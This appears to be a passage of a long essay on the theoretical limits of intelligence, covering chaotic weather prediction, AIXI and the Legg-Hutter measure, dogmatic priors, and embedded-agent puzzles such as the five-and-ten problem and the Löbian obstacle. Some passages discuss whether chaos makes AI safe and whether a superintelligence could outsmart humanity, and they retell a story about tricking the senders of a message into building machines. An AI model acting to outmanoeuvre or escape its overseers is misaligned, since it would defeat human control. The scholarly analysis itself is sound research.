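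Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large weather systems. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason to doubt that AI models can show whether this is true. They trained networks on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well, and small errors grew slowly. A network trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but its errors in predicting the slow variables were about seven times larger. An AI model may therefore suggest that the limit on forecasting is distant because its training data left out the detail that makes errors grow quickly.

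Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with the real atmosphere, which is a good answer to the objection that they only studied a model, but they still used hindsight. A limit of roughly two weeks for single forecasts still has better support, although its exact value is uncertain.

### Acting without a long forecast

An agent can often achieve a goal without predicting everything that will happen on the way. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the copy of Heninger's article on the forum LessWrong, objected that the unpredictability of a table with no player is not evidence about the limits of playing skill. A player can trap the ball on a flipper, see exactly where it is, and plan only the next shot, so prediction errors don't build up from one shot to the next. Heninger himself says good players try to avoid the chaotic parts of the table.

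Replies to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the forum copy of Heninger and Johnson's article, argue that someone with a trustworthy superintelligence could ask it for plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. For example, a town can build flood defences without knowing when the next flood will come.

Probabilities can also guide action. Palmer describes how aid agencies now send supplies before a disaster if the forecast probability of extreme weather passes a threshold. Suppose sending supplies early costs $1 million and saves $10 million if a storm hits. An agency that wants to minimise its average costs should send them whenever the probability of a storm is above 10%. A better forecaster could help the agency send supplies at the right times without ever being certain that a storm will hit.

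These replies are convincing for many goals, and they weaken any argument that chaos makes AI safe. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but argues that an AI could still outsmart humanity. This seems right, since people face the same unpredictable weather. But some tasks require the forecast itself. If someone has to name the day of a storm three weeks ahead, a plan that works in any weather does not help, and nobody can yet steer a storm system to make the prediction come true.

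### Evidence that people have not used

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) supports another objection, that people infer only a small part of what their evidence implies. In the story, humanity is much cleverer than it really is, and stars flicker in a pattern that sends Earth one binary digit a second. After about seven weeks, people have a picture of about four million digits, which they spend ten years analysing before the next picture arrives. They work out the physics of the senders' universe from a series of these pictures. They later trick the senders into building machines for them, which takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for humanity.

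Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that evidence has a limit, because one binary digit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He objects that when people hear "limited", they assume the limit is close to what they can already do.

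The arithmetic supports part of this claim. Twenty well-chosen binary digits can pick out one hypothesis from about a million, and a video frame contains millions of them. But the digits help only if their values depend on which hypothesis is true. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction for a falling apple by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of five centimetres, the difference is less than the width of an atom, far too small for a webcam to detect.

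The claim that relativity would be under consideration is also weaker than it sounds. Yudkowsky's standard is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. Such a reasoner would already be considering relativity before it saw any frames. The apple would have to make relativity more prominent, and the story gives no calculation showing that it would.

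New evidence matters even in the story. After ten years of analysis, two main theories of the first picture remain, and the first 128 digits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, strongly favour one of them. Yudkowsky also designed the fictional world so that people could discover its physics from the pictures, so their success isn't evidence of how much people could learn from real data.

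Weather forecasting gives better evidence for his general point. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records. AI models now rival the best physics-based models after training on about 40 years. The estimate was for a method that looks for close matches in past weather, whereas neural networks can generalise from weaker similarities. The records therefore contained much more usable information than the earlier method could extract.

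On average, Vonich and Hakim's corrections strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements also suggest that this circulation is too weak in the standard weather record, so a better reasoner might have found the fault from existing data. But adding the average correction to every forecast reduced errors by only 1–2% over 30 days. Most of the improvement came from corrections specific to each starting time, which the researchers found using later weather.

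### What unlimited deduction would change

Unlimited deduction would remove the errors that come from calculation. A logically omniscient forecaster that knew the relevant laws would not need to round numbers, divide the atmosphere into boxes or use approximate formulas for clouds. It would still be uncertain about where each cloud was at the start of the forecast.

A logically omniscient forecaster would also make better use of measurements. Weather centres estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining new observations with an earlier forecast. The omniscient forecaster could compare every possible state with the entire record of past observations and discard the states that did not fit.

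Even for a forecaster with unlimited reasoning, many states of the atmosphere would fit the observations. Palmer notes that observations are typically tens of kilometres apart, which leaves errors at the scale of a kilometre almost as large as they can be. Different arrangements of small clouds can agree with every measurement and lead to different weather two or three weeks later. The forecaster could work out how likely each outcome was, given its starting assumptions, but it could not tell which would happen without more measurements.

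Nobody knows how much of today's forecast error comes from using existing measurements badly. Vonich and Hakim cite a study that found that reducing errors in the initial conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Even if better reasoning could achieve that reduction without new instruments, forecasters would gain only about five or six days.

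## AIXI: a mathematical upper bound on intelligence

A weather forecaster with unlimited powers of deduction would still have to assume something about which states of the atmosphere are likely. AIXI is an agent whose starting assumptions cover every world that a computer could simulate, given enough time and memory. No agent can do better than AIXI on one mathematical measure of intelligence. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with a rule for choosing actions.

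### Predicting with every possible program

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter discuss a typical intelligence test question, in which the test-taker must give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, because each number is twice its position *k* in the list. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four positions, and gives 58 for the fifth. Both rules fit the data equally well, and people prefer the first because it is simpler.

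Solomonoff made this preference precise by treating every rule as a program for a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program is a string of binary digits, or bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A rule with complexity *K* gets a starting weight of 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit halves the weight. A list of a trillion zeros gets a fairly large weight because a short program can print it.

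When a new digit arrives, the predictor multiplies each rule's weight by the probability the rule assigned to that digit, so any rule that assigned it zero probability is eliminated. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Solomonoff induction uses the updated weights to predict the next digit.

The method can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose a sequence of binary digits follows a rule with a complexity of 1,000 bits. The probability the predictor assigns to the whole sequence can never fall below 2^(−1000), because the correct rule alone contributes that much. If the predictor always guesses the likelier digit, each wrong guess means the actual digit had a probability of one half or less, so the probability of the sequence so far at least halves. The predictor can therefore make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future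 Prediction Errors* uses the same reasoning to show that the number of errors is of the order of the sequence's complexity.

If the data are partly random, as coin tosses are, no predictor can avoid mistakes, but its probabilities can still approach the true ones. Let μ be the true distribution and *M* Solomonoff's predictor. At each step, take the difference between the probabilities that *M* and μ give to each possible next digit, and square it. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Solomonoff proved that

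expected total of (*M* − μ)² < *K*(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

For a distribution with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693 plus the constant. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter compares Solomonoff's predictor with one that knows μ from the start. If the informed predictor makes *E* errors, Solomonoff's makes only on the order of the square root of *E* more.

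These bounds guarantee fast learning, but they also suggest how much evidence any learner needs. For example, every sequence that begins with 1,000 arbitrary binary digits and continues with zeros has a program not much longer than 1,000 bits. Averaged over all such sequences, any method of prediction gets half of the first 1,000 digits wrong, even with unlimited deduction, because the earlier digits give no clue to the next one. The bounds also do not determine when the mistakes will happen. A predictor could be right for a million years and then make mistakes when a part of the rule that had never mattered begins to affect the sequence.

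### Choosing actions

AIXI applies this method to environments that respond to the agent's actions. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a program that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, AIXI's action at step *t* is

*a*ₜ = arg max(*a*ₜ) Σ(*e*ₜ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*e*ₘ) (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) × ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ),

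where

ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = Σ(ν) 2^(−*K*(ν)) × ν(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ).

The actions are *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, and *m* is the agent's last step. Each *e* is the observation and reward *r* that the agent receives at one step. The symbol in brackets after "max" or Σ shows what the operation ranges over. Σ(*e*ₜ) sums over the possible results of an action, max(*a*ₘ) gives the value of the best action at step *m*, and "arg max" gives the best action itself.

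The letter ν stands for an environment, and the double bar means "given these actions". The second formula defines the mixture ξ as the sum of all the environments, each with Solomonoff's weight. The first formula already includes Bayesian updating, because the results before step *t* are fixed and any environment that made them unlikely contributes little to the sum. The alternation of max and Σ resembles minimax in chess, with an average over the environment's possible responses in place of an opponent's best reply.

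Suppose the agent has two buttons and ten presses, and only three environments are possible. Their shortest programs are 10, 11 and 12 bits long, so their weights are in the ratio 4:2:1.

| Environment | Share of the weight | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | 4/7 | pays 0.5 | pays nothing |
| Jackpot | 2/7 | pays 0.5 | pays 1 |
| Trap | 1/7 | pays 0.5 | pays nothing, and neither button ever pays again |

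Pressing Left ten times earns 5 in every environment. If the agent tries Right first and then does whatever looks best, it earns 4.5 in the dud, 10 in the jackpot and 0 in the trap. The weighted average is 5.43, so AIXI presses Right. If the reward is 1, only the jackpot remains possible and AIXI keeps pressing Right. If the reward is 0, the probability of the dud rises to 80% and that of the trap to 20%, and AIXI switches to Left.

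With only three presses, trying Right first would earn 1.43 on average, compared with 1.5 for Left, so AIXI would not explore. It does not need a separate exploration rule, because the calculation already includes the value of information.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote the score of an agent π as

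Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where μ ranges over the computable environments and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. Simple environments count for more. Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure, because it only plays chess. A program that merely records which actions have paid off after each observation does better, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

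The score is the weighted average of an agent's expected rewards, and AIXI is the agent that maximises this average, so it has the highest score by definition. Legg and Hutter explain that the score came from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore no independent evidence that either the agent or the score captures intelligence. The case for either depends on whether the score matches what people mean by "intelligence".

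The upper bound applies to average performance across environments, so a simpler agent can beat AIXI in a particular one. In the button example, an agent that always presses Left does better than AIXI in both the dud and the trap. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says "Yes", but shoots anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. They hold that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows.

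### How much omniscience AIXI needs

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, but it has to know what every environment program would output. Some of those programs stop producing output without warning, so AIXI needs something close to knowledge of every computation's outcome, including whether it halts. This is more than knowing every theorem of some set of axioms.

Choosing exactly the best action may require more than that knowledge. With it, an agent can calculate the value of each action to any number of decimal places, but if two values agree to a billion places, it may still be unable to tell whether they are equal. Knowing every truth of arithmetic would settle all such ties, but AIXI doesn't need to know that much.

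Leike and Hutter proved that no program can implement AIXI, whichever universal machine supplies the weights. If a program could, an environment could run a copy of it, give no reward as long as the agent did what the copy did, and give the maximum reward forever once the agent did anything else. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight. After enough unrewarded steps, AIXI would expect almost no reward from continuing to match the copy, so its best action would be to deviate. This contradicts the assumption that the copied program always chooses AIXI's best action.

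They also found a fault in the standard definition of AIXI for an unlimited lifetime, which Hutter had published in 2005. The fault had remained for ten years, and nobody could build AIXI to test it. The definition counted rewards only in histories where the environment continues forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives almost no reward but the environment continues, AIXI would choose the second under this definition, even though the first has the higher expected reward.

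Correcting the definition also made the agent easier to approximate. With the original definition, some universal machines make even nearly optimal actions impossible to compute in the limit. The corrected definition allows a limit-computable version for every universal machine, provided we accept a small fixed shortfall. The shortfall can instead shrink towards zero over time.

If the agent already knows its environment, and the environment never ends, a program can compute nearly optimal actions and halt. AIXI is uncomputable because it has to learn which of all possible programs describes its environment. In chess, by contrast, the rules are known, and the only obstacle to perfect play is the amount of computation the search requires.

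### How the universal machine can ruin AIXI

Kolmogorov complexity depends on which universal machine runs the programs, but the choice matters little for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines changes the complexity of every rule by at most the interpreter's length. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, the limit on wrong guesses rises by at most 100.

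Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. The problem arises even in the button example. Suppose a different universal machine has a shorter program for the trap, while the dud stays twice as likely as the jackpot. Once the trap has 25% of the weight, pressing Right is not worth the risk, however many presses the agent has left. AIXI then always presses Left. All three environments give the same results for Left, so AIXI's probabilities never change, and if it is in the jackpot environment, it never finds out.

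Leike and Hutter's general construction, the dogmatic prior, takes any computable pattern of behaviour and adds an environment that acts like the usual mixture while the agent follows the pattern, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The prior puts almost all its weight on this environment. AIXI then follows the pattern as long as the expected future reward from doing so stays above a small threshold, and following it produces no evidence that the threat is false.

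One such pattern predicts every third digit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns a third of the available reward, while random guessing would earn half. If the threshold is 1%, this prior's universal machine needs an interpreter of only about seven bits to run ordinary programs. The limit on a pure predictor's mistakes would rise only slightly with the same weights.

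AIXI's behaviour also depends on its horizon. If it maximises only the next reward, threats about the future have no effect on it and it predicts sequences well.

A second construction makes every action equally good for AIXI. Its universal machine requires each program to begin with a string of random bits as long as the agent's lifetime, and uses each bit to decide whether to reverse the corresponding action. The environment therefore receives a random action whatever the agent chooses.

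The same constructions change the ranking of agents. For any version of AIXI, Leike and Hutter can choose weights under which it scores close to zero while another agent scores close to 1. They add an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever, and they give this environment nearly all the weight. Under other weights, an agent that does nothing scores close to the highest possible score.

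Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, because whenever two agents behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second. They concluded that no objective and nontrivial proof of AIXI's optimality remained for the class of all computable environments, and that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

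Defenders can reply that nobody would choose a machine on which an elaborate threat has a short program, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the rankings, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and proved that his method gives no answer. Requiring a machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen.

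Another answer is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives Thompson sampling as an example, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that one were real. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a limit-computable agent that explores enough for its average shortfall to vanish in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter point out that such agents must sometimes take actions they expect to be extremely dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of vanishing shortfall by falling into a trap, because every action is optimal when none can earn any reward.

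The dogmatic prior therefore seriously weakens the case for AIXI as an objective upper bound on intelligence, even if no sensible person would use that prior. For any fixed set of weights, it is still true that no agent outperforms AIXI on average. But without a reason to prefer one set, "the most intelligent possible agent" does not identify a particular agent.

### Whether all computable worlds are the right test

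A separate objection is that nobody needs an agent to succeed in every world a computer could simulate. Suppose the shortest description of an environment much like ours takes 1,000 bits, which is probably far too few. Its weight is then 2^(−1000), so an agent that was useless there would lose at most about 10^(−301) from its score. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

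*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. Without that principle, the weights in the score need another justification.

Legg and Hutter defend the choice of worlds partly by arguing that no known law of physics is uncomputable, so the class should contain the real world or a close approximation to it. They also answer a criticism based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all methods perform equally well when every problem counts equally. Their score avoids this result by giving simple environments more weight, but the critics question that weighting.

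*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg and Hutter, acknowledges that the average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for useful systems. It suggests limiting the tasks to those of present or future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The paper also accepts that a specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but argues that AIXI must eventually win as the set becomes broader.

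Their most useful suggestion is to compare a trained AI model with an AIXI given the same training data. The data would rule out or reduce the weight of most of the simple worlds that dominate the original score, leaving worlds that resemble ours. This largely resolves the objection about irrelevant worlds. The score would still depend on the choice of universal machine, because the data would contain little evidence about actions nobody had tried.

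Others have objected that the score ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter reply that people do not judge intelligence by efficiency. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That is a reasonable view of the word, but it means the score does not reflect the efficient use of computation that real agents depend on.

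### The endpoint of a continuum

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score to place machines on a scale. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, an ASI would finish perhaps ten times sooner. AIXI is at the top of the scale, which increasingly powerful systems could approach but never reach.

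The paper does not use the score literally, which is sensible because nobody can calculate where a person or a machine falls on it. Whether scores spread along a continuum also depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter describe weights under which an agent's first action almost entirely determines its score, so that every agent scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999.

A computable agent could achieve a nearly perfect score, although nobody could build it. If rewards count for 5% less with each step into the future, rewards after the first 100 steps make up only 0.6% of the total. A program with a table of AIXI's actions for those 100 steps would therefore score within 0.6% of the maximum. Such a program exists, but even with only two possible results per step, the table would need about 2^100 entries, and no general method could fill it in.

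Genewein and colleagues stress that ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and list six kinds of limit. The last column, which is not part of their list, compares each limit with AIXI.

| Limit on ASI | Examples | Whether AIXI shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light; the energy needed to erase information | Its reasoning takes no time or energy |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace | Yes |
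| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials | Yes, in a world like ours |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements | Yes |
| Complexity theory | Problems that take too long to solve | No |
| Logic | Gödel's theorems; the halting problem | Its definition assumes answers about halting |

AIXI is a loose upper bound on what machines can do because it is free of several limits that would restrict any real system. The paper acknowledges that even the full list of limits does not allow anyone to predict whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. On complexity, it makes the same points as Gwern about worst cases and approximate solutions.

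### Pretraining as universal prediction

The paper also connects AIXI with the way companies train language models. In pretraining, a model predicts the next piece of a text and receives a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a penalty of 10 bits. The total penalty is the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help, so better prediction means better compression. Solomonoff's predictor has an expected total penalty at most about *K*(μ) bits above that of a predictor that knows the true distribution μ.

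Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining as an approximation of universal compression with limited resources. A network trained on enough different sequences can learn to predict roughly as Bayesian updating would, without recalculating the weight of every hypothesis. In principle, training on the outputs of randomly chosen programs could bring it closer and closer to Solomonoff's predictor.

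An agent can also rely largely on prediction to choose its actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes an agent that predicts the total reward over a fixed number of steps after each action, without modelling its environment. The total is rounded down to one of *M* levels, so the rounding error is less than 1/*M*.

This gives some theoretical reason to expect that current methods could go further. But the theory assumes a network large enough to represent the right predictor and a training method good enough to find it, without estimating how large or how good. It also doesn't establish that internet text, which people wrote for their own purposes, is a good substitute for the outputs of all programs. The paper calls its arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and mentions that current models still have weaknesses in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

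They concede that a significant gap remains between AIXI and present practice, and that the theory has not been the main source of modern progress. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build an engine. They also think someone may build an ASI before theory and practice converge. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of its environment, and the original theory does not cover several such agents together, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends it to both cases.

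### What computable versions have achieved

Hutter designed a computable version called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* and gives each one time *t* per action. Its running time per action grows roughly as *t* × 2^*l*. Even with *l* at 100 bits, there are about 10^30 programs, so nobody can run it for any interesting purpose. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a bad prior for AIXI*tl*, named after Gödel, that stops it from taking any action.

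More practical versions of AIXI don't consider every program. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues replaced the set of all environments with a limited family of statistical models, and estimated the value of actions by sampling possible futures, much as Go programs of the time did. Their program started without knowing the rules and learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. The results were impressive for one general method, but these games were tiny compared with chess or Go.

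In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn universal prediction by training them on sequences produced by random programs. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other tasks. The experiments support the principle, but they used short sequences and fairly small networks, so they do not show how well it works at the scale of a modern language model.

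The score has been almost as hard to use as the agent. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test, which they noted is difficult because a program can compute the score only in the limit. The natural approach is to generate random programs, run an agent in the environments they describe, and average the results. An older, related test, the C-Test, avoids the problem by using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. People taking it continue sequences such as a, d, g, j or fill in a missing letter, and Legg and Hutter report that its results for humans were intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that the test is static. The sequences do not change in response to the answers, so a person never has to decide whether to try an unfamiliar action.

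## Agents that must reason about themselves and about each other

AIXI receives observations from the world and acts on it, but its reasoning takes place outside that world. Every real agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, a video game player who is outside every game he thinks about, with Emmy, who lives in the environment she is trying to change. Emmy's next decision is a fact about that environment, so if she were logically omniscient and knew the environment's laws and present state, she would know her decision before she made it. It is not obvious that such an agent makes sense.

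### Two players who know everything

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the other's source code. If both could predict perfectly and act on their predictions, the game could have no outcome, because whichever player lost would have foreseen it and switched.

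The obvious way to predict a program is to run it, but if two players each start by running the other, neither ever finishes. The economist Ken Binmore observed in 1987 that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly but cannot "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

Even a machine with a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, cannot in general predict another machine with the same oracle, though it can predict any ordinary program. A stronger oracle would make it possible to predict both of these machines, but not a machine that used the stronger oracle.

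Logical omniscience leads to a contradiction when several deterministic agents each gain by defying the others' predictions, but it is a consistent assumption in many other settings. Two omniscient chess players can know everything about each other, because a perfect move is no worse when the opponent expects it. An omniscient astronomer can predict an eclipse, because the Moon does not react to predictions.

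Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. If both players of matching pennies toss fair coins, neither gains from knowing the other's strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. But the standard theory lists the players separately from the rest of the world and assigns them strategies. Fallenstein and her co-authors object that real players are physical objects like rocks or clouds, so an agent should be able to reason about them in the same way.

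### Why AIXI cannot consider itself

AIXI's hypotheses are the environments that a program can generate, and no program can compute AIXI's choices. Its hypotheses therefore don't include any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this "a pretty fundamental flaw", because dealing with equally powerful systems matters in the real world.

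Solomonoff's predictor has a similar weakness. If each digit of a binary sequence is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, the predictor gets every digit wrong. This doesn't contradict the limit on its mistakes, which applies only to sequences that a program can generate, and no program can generate this one. But an opponent with a copy of the predictor could easily produce the sequence and win every round of matching pennies.

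AIXI also can't represent a change in its own reasoning. Its formula assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. If it were considering whether to take a drug that would impair its judgement, it could at best model the drug as making the world stop responding properly to its actions.

Some of AIXI's guarantees hold despite this problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its predictions are nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, whether or not the true world is among its hypotheses. The known guarantees about its actions, however, assume that it is. Without that assumption, an agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever.

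Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem. An agent that takes AIXI's behaviour into account has a different best course of action from AIXI, so the new agent is itself missing from the expanded list of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same loop for two players. When the first player adds the second's strategy to the possibilities it considers, its own best strategy may change, and the second player then has to add the first player's new strategy. The loop ends only if the set of strategies already contains the best responses to itself.

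### The five-and-ten problem

A single agent in a very simple world can also get into trouble by reasoning about itself. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the world as a program *U* that outputs 5 if the agent outputs 5, and 10 if the agent outputs 10. The agent is a program *A* that knows the code of both. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form

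"if *A* = 5 then *U* = *x*, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = *y*",

where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5. If it reaches the end of its search without finding one, it takes the $10.

The search might succeed even though $10 is more than $5, because in formal logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes the $5, the sentence "if *A* = 10 then *U* = 0" is true because *A* is not 10.

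Let *P* be the sentence "if *A* = 5 then *U* = 5, and if *A* = 10 then *U* = 0". Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent will find the proof and take the $5. Then the first half of *P* is true because *U* is 5, and the second half is true because *A* is not 10. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent can prove this from the code of the two programs.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about sets of axioms like the agent's. If the axioms prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", they also prove *P*. An agent that searches for long enough will therefore find a proof of *P* and take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof spurious.

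The agent has made no logical mistake, because *P* is true. Experience won't correct the agent either, since it receives the $5 it expected and never learns what would have happened if it had taken the $10. Taking the $10 would have been equally consistent, because *U* would then have been 10 and no true sentence of the required form would have made the $5 look better.

This is a counterexample to the idea that more deduction always helps. An agent with a short search gives up and takes the $10, while one with a long search takes the $5. A logically omniscient agent in the strict sense, one that knew every theorem of its axioms, would also take the $5. The fault is in the rule that turns theorems into choices, because it treats a vacuously true conditional as a forecast of what taking the $10 would cause. An outsider choosing a program to replace the agent would see that one that outputs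 10 earns more. Extra deduction helps only if the agent has a sound way of using its conclusions, and researchers have no generally accepted decision rule for an agent that can deduce its own actions.

Some simple repairs fail. For example, the agent could search for proofs about both actions, shortest first, and take the note that the first such proof shows to be worth more. In the simple world it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if *U* is a complicated program with the same behaviour, the genuine proof becomes longer while the spurious one hardly grows, so the agent can find the spurious proof first and take the $5.

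Using probabilities instead of proofs creates a different difficulty. The probability of an outcome given an action is

P(outcome and action) / P(action).

A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code gives probability zero to any action it will not take, so the formula for expected utility conditional on that action becomes 0/0. A little uncertainty avoids the division by zero but does not guarantee sensible answers. Suppose an agent always goes left, and only a cosmic ray that damaged its circuits could make it go right. It will expect going right to end badly, because it would be malfunctioning. It may keep going left for that reason alone, even if the right-hand path is better.

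A better repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It then learns from experience what the $10 note is worth. But an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action taken as a matter of policy. For example, a security guard who steals once at random might get away with it, but an interviewer who could read the guard's source code would never hire one who stole reliably.

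The problem also remains without logical omniscience, because an ordinary reasoner can still work out what it is about to do. People seem to handle this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may think they would have to be blind to take the $5, but still realises taking the $5 would leave them with less money. Demski and Garrabrant say nobody yet understands what people are doing when they reason this way.

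### Trusting a successor

An agent that builds a more capable successor has to rely on reasoning it has not done itself, and so does anyone who makes a long-term plan. For example, a driver visiting a new city chooses the route in advance but leaves the details to their future self. Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection for trusting a smarter agent to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do.

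This problem does not show up in a model where the designer is large enough to simulate its successor exactly. It also does not show up in ordinary probability theory, which assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent can work out everything its successor will do if it knows what the successor will know and that the successor will act rationally.

A better model gives the designer unlimited time to search for proofs but requires it to approve the successor by a general argument. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in 2013. Suppose the designer performs an action only after proving from its axioms that the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The natural argument is that any action the successor proves to be safe is safe. To complete it, the designer must prove, for every possible action, that if the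 axioms prove the action is safe, then it is safe.

Löb's theorem blocks this, because the axioms prove that sentence only for actions they already prove safe. The designer would therefore have to check each action separately, which is the work it wanted to delegate. If the axioms proved such a sentence for every statement, they would prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so, by Löb's theorem, they would prove that 0 = 1. Demski and Garrabrant call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

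A designer can still trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. A designer using ZFC can trust one that uses ordinary arithmetic, because ZFC proves that all the theorems of arithmetic are true. But each generation would then have weaker axioms than the last, which a theory of self-improvement should avoid. Trusting a successor without such a proof risks the procrastination paradox. An agent can postpone a task because it trusts tomorrow's self to do it, but tomorrow's self can reason in the same way, so the task never gets done.

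The obstacle may arise partly from the demand for proof. Engineers trust machines on the basis of evidence and testing, and an agent that was 99.9% confident in its successor would not need to prove that its axioms were sound. This objection seems reasonable, but it needs a theory of how a limited agent can justify such confidence in a more capable one. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, and the question does not arise for an omniscient agent. The proof-based model is still useful because it reveals a difficulty that exact simulation had hidden. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any outcome above a fixed threshold.

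### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues propose a way for unlimited agents to predict one another without contradiction. They imagine a device called a reflective oracle, which programs can query about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than some number *p*. The program making the query and the program it concerns may both use the same oracle. The oracle always answers "yes" if the true probability is above *p* and "no" if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

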